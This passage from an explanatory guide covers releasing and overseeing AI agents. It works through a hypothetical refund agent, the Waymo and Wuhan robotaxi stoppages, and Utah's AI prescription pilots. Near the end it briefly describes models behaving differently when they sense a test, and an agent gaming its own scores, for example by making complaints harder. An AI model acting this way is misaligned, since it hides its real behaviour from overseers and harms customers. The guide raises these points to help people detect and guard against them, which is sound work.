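Waiting ten seconds at a junction where the traffic lights are out is a sensible precaution for one car, but hundreds of cars doing so on the same evening can block a city. Waymo wrote in its blog post that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fallback's good record therefore came from smaller emergencies with fewer cars. The operating envelope should specify how many units can run at once, as well as the users, tools and conditions.

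A common-cause failure occurs when one event makes many copies of a system, or a system and its backup, fail together. Waymo's cars in San Francisco ran the same software, relied on the same pool of remote staff and faced the same blackout. The blackout also reached some of Waymo's buildings.

A backup can help much less if it shares causes of failure with the main system. Suppose the shop's agent and its backup are each unavailable for one hour in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both are down for one hour in a million. But if 5% of each system's downtime comes from something they share, such as the company that hosts both models, the shared failures alone take both down for 0.05 × 1/1,000 of the time, or one hour in 20,000. That is 50 times as much joint downtime, although each system is as reliable as before. Halving each system's downtime would only halve the joint downtime,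 whereas moving the backup to a different host might remove most of it.

Reliability engineers call that 5% the beta factor. It is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare, so the shop should instead list everything that the agent and its fallback both depend on. The list might include the model's host, the order database, the login system, the office network and the employee who knows how to restart them.

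The same exercise for a car fleet would include the mobile network. During the power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's staff could still communicate with the cars. Smith points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communication, the cars would have had no remote help.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The police said no one was injured and that they suspected a system failure. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing Chinese media, reports that more than 100 cars stalled. Some stopped on elevated roads, where passengers can't easily walk away, and Gioino reports that people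 were stuck for up to two hours.

Reports differ on how much help passengers got. One passenger, quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), waited ten minutes, pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who blamed a network fault. The passenger then opened the door and left. But iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the emergency buttons and in-car phones brought no effective help, and that other drivers ran into the back of stopped cars. Both accounts could be true, because a help line may answer the first callers promptly but fail to help later ones.

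iFeng also states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and therefore stopped where they were. It gives no source for this. The explanation fits the passenger's story and the sudden stop, but Baidu and the government have not confirmed it. Neither had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily found no published explanation in early September.

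If iFeng is right, the two incidents had different triggers. Waymo's cars could still reach the help desk, but it had too few people, while Baidu's cars lost the connection. More staff would therefore have helped only in San Francisco. In both cities, though, cars stopped in traffic when they met a problem they couldn't solve, and a single event in each city stopped many of them at once.

Chinese authorities responded much more forcefully than American authorities. Baidu's service in Wuhan shut down the next day. China then stopped issuing permits for new robotaxis and told local governments to review their own pilots. It began granting permits again in July, after an industry-wide review. Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan's suburbs in August, avoiding the busy centre. Because nobody has published the cause, outsiders can't check whether Baidu has fixed it.

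A new mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, takes effect in July 2027. It addresses the weakness seen in Wuhan, though it isn't purely a response to Wuhan because it turns a voluntary 2024 standard into law. 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, reports that a level 4 car in trouble must try to move to a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic and stop there. The June draft also required such cars to manage risk without relying on remote assistance for the driving itself (Internet Info Agency, 2026). Models already approved would have until August 2028 to comply.

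Shanghai has gone further and regulated the human helpers. An unofficial guide, *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), summarises the city's October rules for test and demonstration vehicles. A company must send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. It must also have one remote safety officer per car or, with approval, at least one for every three cars. With one officer for every three cars, the invented fleet of 800 would have 267 officers, who could handle about 10,700 requests an hour, more than twice the 4,800 the fleet generates. But they could not help cars that had lost their connection, and reaching 100 stranded cars on time would take many crews.

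### Drills

A fallback that nobody has used may not work, so the organisation has to rehearse it. Large internet companies even cause controlled faults in their live services, a practice called chaos engineering. The organisation can start with a copy of its systems and move to the live service only when it knows how to end the drill quickly.

In a shutdown drill, an employee who is normally on duty switches off the agent during a busy hour, without help from its developers. The shop then counts the refunds that were in progress and checks each one against the bank's records. It should also crash the agent at every step of a refund, including between the money leaving and the ledger recording it, because an orderly shutdown may never interrupt a refund at that point. The drill succeeds if every customer ends up with exactly one refund or an open case, and staff can tell which.

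**Rollback.** The shop restores the previous version and has it process cases the current version has started. It also restores the data from a backup and times the whole job. The backup should be kept where the agent can't reach it, or the fault that destroys the data may destroy the backup too, as happened at PocketOS.

**Loss of the human helpers.** The shop closes the staff queue for two hours and watches what the agent does with cases it can't settle. Those cases should wait, and customers should get a message about the delay. It would be dangerous to approve refunds automatically when nobody has answered within an hour, because an overload would then switch off the review when more cases needed it.

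A car company should run two versions of this drill. On a closed track, it can cut the connection while a car is in a junction, on a bridge or in a tunnel, and check where the car stops. To test the help desk, it can have real employees answer requests from simulated cars. With the invented figures, seven employees and 80 simulated cars would reproduce the overload at a tenth of the scale.

**Time to detect and contain.** In this drill, someone plants a harmless fault without telling the staff on duty. The shop then measures three intervals: from the start of the fault to the first alert, from the alert to the decision to stop, and from that decision to the last wrong action. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service about 55 minutes after requests surged, and traffic signals had been dark since noon. Its filing doesn't show how long it then took to clear the last car from the road.

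The shop already has a natural time limit, because its refunds leave two hours after approval. If a fault approves €6,000 an hour in refunds that nobody is owed, and the shop takes T hours to detect and stop it, the money it can no longer cancel is

€6,000 × (T − 2), or nothing if T is less than 2

A daytime drill might take 40 minutes and cost nothing. If the same drill at 2 AM takes five hours because the alert goes to an empty office, the shop loses €18,000. It could pay someone to be on call, or hold overnight refunds until 10 AM, which is cheaper and hardly bothers customers.

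Shutdown drills are too few to establish a failure rate. After ten successful shutdowns in a row, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Drills are useful because they expose specific faults, such as an expired password, a backup that won't load or a phone number that belongs to a former employee. The operator should therefore vary the hour, the staff and the fault, and repeat any failed drill after the cause is fixed.

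## Deciding on release and keeping the decision current

The shop now has results from its tests, audit and drills. Someone has to decide whether the refund agent may handle all 40,000 requests a month.

### Limits that good scores can't offset

Suppose the shop scored the agent from 0 to 100 on speed, cost, politeness and safety, and took the average. An agent with a severe failure in 1 of every 100 requests would get 99 for safety, and one with a severe failure in 1 of every 10,000 would get 99.99. The first has 400 severe failures a month and the second has 4, but this difference changes the average by only a quarter of a point. The first agent could therefore get the higher average by being slightly more polite. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, separate from their overall score.

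The shop should therefore list the conditions that the agent has to meet whatever its other results:

- It has no more than one severe failure per 10,000 requests.
- The gate refuses every forbidden request that the testers send.
- An outside reviewer can reconstruct past refunds from the records.
- After a sudden shutdown, every customer has exactly one refund or an open case.

The shop can trade off everything else. Suppose a cautious version of the agent hands over 2,000 more requests a month and makes 150 fewer ordinary errors. At €4 per review and €80 per error, the extra reviews cost €8,000 and the avoided errors save €12,000, so the cautious version is better.

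A hard limit can rule out an agent that is safer than the people it would replace. The shop's staff make about two severe mistakes per 10,000 requests, and an agent that made 1.5 would still fail the test. The shop could reasonably choose a looser limit, but it has to do so before it sees the results. Otherwise it can make any agent pass by moving the limit.

### Writing down the argument

An assurance case is a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It applies the idea of a safety case to claims of any kind. Part of the shop's case might look like this:

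| Claim | Evidence | Doubt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds go to the right person | Clean test requests; the gate pays only the account that paid for the order | The customer may have closed that account | The shop checks with the bank before paying |
| No customer sees another's data | Clean test requests; the agent can open only one customer's records at a time | Two customers may share a name and address | The shop tests 600 requests from such households |
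| Staff can stop the agent in time | Two-hour hold; a drill that took 40 minutes | At 2 AM, the alert goes to an empty office | Overnight refunds wait until 10 AM |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, name three ways such work can fail. The people doing it may address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public and others who depend on them.

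Their example of the wrong risks comes from aviation. They know of no accident in which a modern aircraft's software failed because engineers had checked it badly against its requirements; the mistakes were in the requirements themselves. Before the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS control system, engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single sensor failing. The shop could make the same kind of mistake if it tested payments thoroughly but never listed the disclosure of customer data as a hazard.

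Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing, simulated attacks and robustness checks give very low confidence in systems built on machine learning. They distinguish what someone has measured from what they need to know. The shop has measured that the agent handled a set of test requests without a severe failure, but it needs to know that the agent will pay the right people next month. To draw that conclusion from the tests, it has to argue that the test requests resemble real ones, that its checks catch severe failures, and that the version in service is the one it tested.

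They also ask whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. An agent whose severe failure rate is at the shop's limit would get through the 300-request pilot without a severe failure 97% of the time, and an agent with ten times that rate would do so 74% of the time, so the pilot hardly distinguishes them. With 3,000 requests the figures are 74% and 5%, so a run without a severe failure would be good evidence that the agent isn't ten times over the limit. But an agent at twice the limit would still pass 55% of the time.

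The people who write the case often want the release to go ahead, so Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. They therefore put doubts into the case itself, like those in the third column of the table, and require the writers to refute each one or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They also recommend counter-cases, which argue the opposite conclusion. For example, the shop could ask an employee who handles complaints to write two pages on why the agent should not go live.

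Their strict standard for accepting a conclusion is that nobody should be able to conceive of new information that would change the judgement. Almost anyone who deploys a language model can imagine such information, so the shop can't meet this standard for the agent's behaviour. It can get closer for the parts that fixed rules control. An argument from design is generally stronger than one from probability. For example, a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Similarly, "the payment tool can't send money to a new account" is a better argument than "the agent rarely asks it to".

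As well as assessing the system, they would have the organisation consider how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed, and whether the organisation could recover. A staged release keeps that harm small by widening use step by step, with a test before each step.

### What happens at each stage

The first stage is usually shadow mode, in which the agent works on real requests but its decisions have no effect. The refund agent proposes a refund, and an employee decides the case as usual without seeing the proposal. With 40,000 requests a month, the shop could collect 30,000 proposals in about three weeks at no risk to customers.

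Shadow mode doesn't reproduce everything that happens in live use, since customers never answer the agent's questions and fraudsters have no reason to adapt to an agent that can't pay them. The employees' decisions it is compared against can also be wrong. At two severe mistakes per 10,000 requests, staff would make about six in 30,000, so someone has to investigate each disagreement.

Next, the agent handles a small share of traffic for real, and its share grows if the results are good. Each step needs written conditions for advancing and going back.

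### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah can suspend particular rules for a company so that it can try out an AI system under an agreement with the state. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health launched an app that prescribes acne treatment to new patients after a questionnaire and a face scan. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

| Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
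|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

To advance, Nolla must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs the state's written approval.

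By the 3/p rule, 100 patients without an error would rule out error rates above about 3%. If the next 400 patients get prescriptions that nobody checked beforehand, a 3% rate would mean 12 errors. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or 60 errors among 10,000 later patients.

Results that only just meet the agreement target would show much less. With five disagreements in the first 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%, and with 25 in 500, about 7%. Not every disagreement is a harmful error, and the separate target of no serious adverse events is stricter. But both review stages could be over before anyone notices a side effect that takes six months to appear.

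These samples may be large enough for acne, which Nolla calls "well understood, low risk", but they would be too small for a drug that could kill one patient in 500 if the AI prescribed it wrongly.

Utah set stricter targets for Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review beforehand, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. A system with a true agreement rate of 98% would pass the first check about 44% of the time but the second less than 1% of the time. The larger sample is much better at catching an inadequate system, but by then those 1,000 requests have gone through without prior review.

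The earliest of the three pilots, in which Doctronic's AI renews common prescriptions, has less definite conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists benchmarks such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no pass marks. However, either side can end the agreement at any time, and it lapses if Doctronic breaches its obligations and can't present an adequate plan to correct the breach.

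Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot in April 2026. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't cover later use, when physicians review renewals only after they are issued. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in JAMA Health Forum that found meaningful safeguards but little pre-launch evidence. The analysis also called for independent evaluation and public reporting. The state has since started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

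### The decision on the refund agent

Suppose the refund agent has handled 3,000 test requests without a severe failure. This rules out only severe failure rates above 1 in 1,000. At full traffic, the agent could still have close to 40 severe failures a month, and the shop tolerates 4. The shop therefore doesn't have enough evidence for a full release, even though the agent hasn't failed the test.

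It can justify a limited release. At 10% of traffic, the agent handles 4,000 requests a month, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean only 4 severe failures a month. Refunds are also capped at €200 and held for two hours, so staff can cancel some of the wrong ones. If other severe failures cost about €300 each to put right, the shop would lose at most about €1,200 in an average month.

The cap and the hold don't help with disclosures, because the shop can't take back an address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. So during the limited release, the agent should be able to open only the logged-in customer's records, and a program should hold any reply that contains an address or account number that isn't in those records.

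One objection is that a limit of four failures a month protects the shop better than it protects the customers. Each customer in the 10% may face ten times the risk the shop considers acceptable. The shop should tell these customers that an AI system is handling their request and let them choose a person instead, as Doctronic's patients can.

At 4,000 requests a month, collecting the 30,000 clean cases for a full release would take 7.5 months. The shop can go faster by widening the release as the evidence grows, while keeping the possible number of severe failures at four a month:

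| Clean cases so far | Highest rate not ruled out | Share of traffic | Severe failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tests | 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4 |
| 7,500 live | 1 in 2,500 | 25% | 4 |
| 15,000 live | 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 4 |
| 30,000 live | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 4 |

On this schedule, the agent reaches full traffic in just under three and a half months. But the shop may learn of some failures only when customers complain. If it waits a month before counting a case as clean, the schedule takes about five and a half months, compared with eight and a half at a constant 10%.

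The shop also needs a way to recognise a severe failure in live use, where nobody has prepared the right answers. A program can compare each payment with the bank's records. Employees can read the agent's messages to check for other customers' data. At a minute per request, this reading would take about 67 hours a month at first.

For full release, the 30,000 live cases should all come from one version of the agent, and the load tests, attack tests and drills should cover full traffic. In the meantime, the shop needs conditions for going back:

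- **A severe failure.** The agent stops paying the same day and staff take over. If the shop changes the agent to fix the cause, the count starts again at zero.
- **Too many refusals at the gate.** Suppose the gate blocks 20 payments to wrong accounts in 4,000 requests. No money has gone astray, but the agent is choosing the wrong account once in 200 requests, and only the gate is preventing the harm. The agent should return to shadow mode.
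- **An overloaded staff queue.** The shop reduces the agent's share of traffic until employees can keep up.

The shop should write down who can order each step. The employee on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking the manager who wants it released.

### Why good results may not last

As with the airline's group bookings, the agent's failure rate can rise without any change to the agent. After Christmas, many people return gifts that someone else paid for. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong person in 1 of every 1,000 gift returns. If gift returns are 1% of requests, this adds 0.1 severe failures per 10,000 requests. At 15%, it adds 1.5 per 10,000, which is over the limit by itself. The shop should therefore monitor the mix of requests as well as the failures, since it can notice a surge in gift returns long before it can measure a change in such a rare failure.

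Severe failures are also too rare to compare directly between tests and live use, but ordinary mistakes are common enough. If the agent made ordinary mistakes on 10% of the 3,000 test requests and makes them on 13% of its first 4,000 live ones, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Something about live use is harder than the test, and the shop should find out what it is before widening the release.

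A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Some recent models write during tests that they may be being tested, which makes good results weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use. Shadow mode helps because it uses real requests, which don't contain clues such as a customer named "Test User 17".

Then there are deliberate changes. Pan and colleagues recommend writing down in advance which changes will require new evidence. For the refund agent, the list might be:

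| Change | What the shop has to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | The severe failure rate, confidence scores and resistance to attack |
| New prompt or refund policy | The requests it affects, plus a sample of the rest |
| New tool or data format | Fault tests, the gate and the audit trail |
| New language, country or product | Cases of that kind |
| More traffic or a higher payment cap | Load tests, attack tests and drills |
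| Fewer staff or new working hours | Handover and shutdown drills |
| Memory that the agent builds up from past cases | The same as for a new model version |
| A newly published attack | Resistance to that attack, even if the shop has changed nothing |

Frequent updates can make the severe failure limit impossible to check in live use. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, a 10% release produces only 8,000 cases per version, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 2,700. The shop could ask the supplier to keep one version available for a year. It could also maintain 30,000 test cases, run them on each new version within days, and then run a short live stage. If it can do neither, it should keep the agent on a smaller share of traffic.

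Even a small adjustment can affect cases that nobody has tested. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to physicians, who thought 31% of the referrals were overly cautious. Co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The additional approvals would be cases that the old version would have referred, so its record on approvals would be poor evidence about them.

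An agreement can require approval for such changes. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may provide only the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment to it. The agreement lasts 12 months.

### Turning incidents into tests

Engineers use the name FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system) for a routine that turns each failure into a fix and then checks the fix. For the March refund that went to a closed account, it could work like this:

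1. An employee records the complaint, its severity and the version of the agent that handled the request.
2. The audit trail shows that the agent paid the account listed in the order database, which was out of date.
3. Testers write new cases with closed accounts, expired cards and changed names. They run these on the old version first, because a test that the faulty version passes doesn't reproduce the problem.
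4. The shop adds a check with the bank before each payment.
5. Testers run the new cases and all the old ones, since a fix can break something else. The new cases stay in the test set.
6. The shop compares the failure rate in live use before and after the fix.

The last step works well only for common failures. If a failure used to happen once in 10,000 requests, the shop would need about 30,000 requests without it to show that the rate had fallen. Until then, the main evidence for the fix is that cases that failed before it now pass.

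The comparison in step 6 has to use failure rates, as the Waymo and Zoox comparison did, because the agent's share of traffic may have grown in the meantime. Pan and colleagues consider incident reports without exposure data useful for studying causes, but not for estimating rates.

This works only if the reports arrive. Doctronic must tell users how to complain directly to the state and report every complaint and adverse health outcome it learns of. The shop could similarly give customers a complaint address that the agent doesn't handle.

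### Gaming the conditions

Once a release depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the system. Suppose the shop adopted Nolla's target of 95% agreement. Its agent gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, so it fails. If it hands staff the 200 requests it is least confident about, it gets 770 of the remaining 800 right, or 96%, and passes. This is a legitimate way to use the agent, but the agent is no better and the staff have 200 more cases. The shop's claim guards against this by limiting handovers.

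The definition of agreement matters too. Physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended. When the first physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and counting renewals that either physician considered appropriate raised the figure to 97%. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target on the first figure and meet it on the second. A second opinion is reasonable because physicians disagree with one another, but sending only the disagreements to a second physician can only raise the score. A fairer method would also send a sample of the agreements, to measure how often the second physician objects to a renewal that the first one approved.

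If the team that wants the release also classifies the failures by severity, it may label a misdirected €15 refund as moderate because the amount is small, even though the shop's definition makes any payment to the wrong person severe. Someone outside the team should classify the failures and recheck a sample of those labelled moderate.

An agent that learns from its own scores can also raise them by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. If the shop counted every request without a complaint as a success, the agent could score higher by making it harder to complain. Pan and colleagues warn about this and want independent tests of every change that a self-improving system makes to itself. They also want each reported incident rate tied to a dated version of the rules for measuring it. If the shop redefines "severe failure" in June, it has to recalculate May's figures under the new definition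 before it can say whether the agent has improved.
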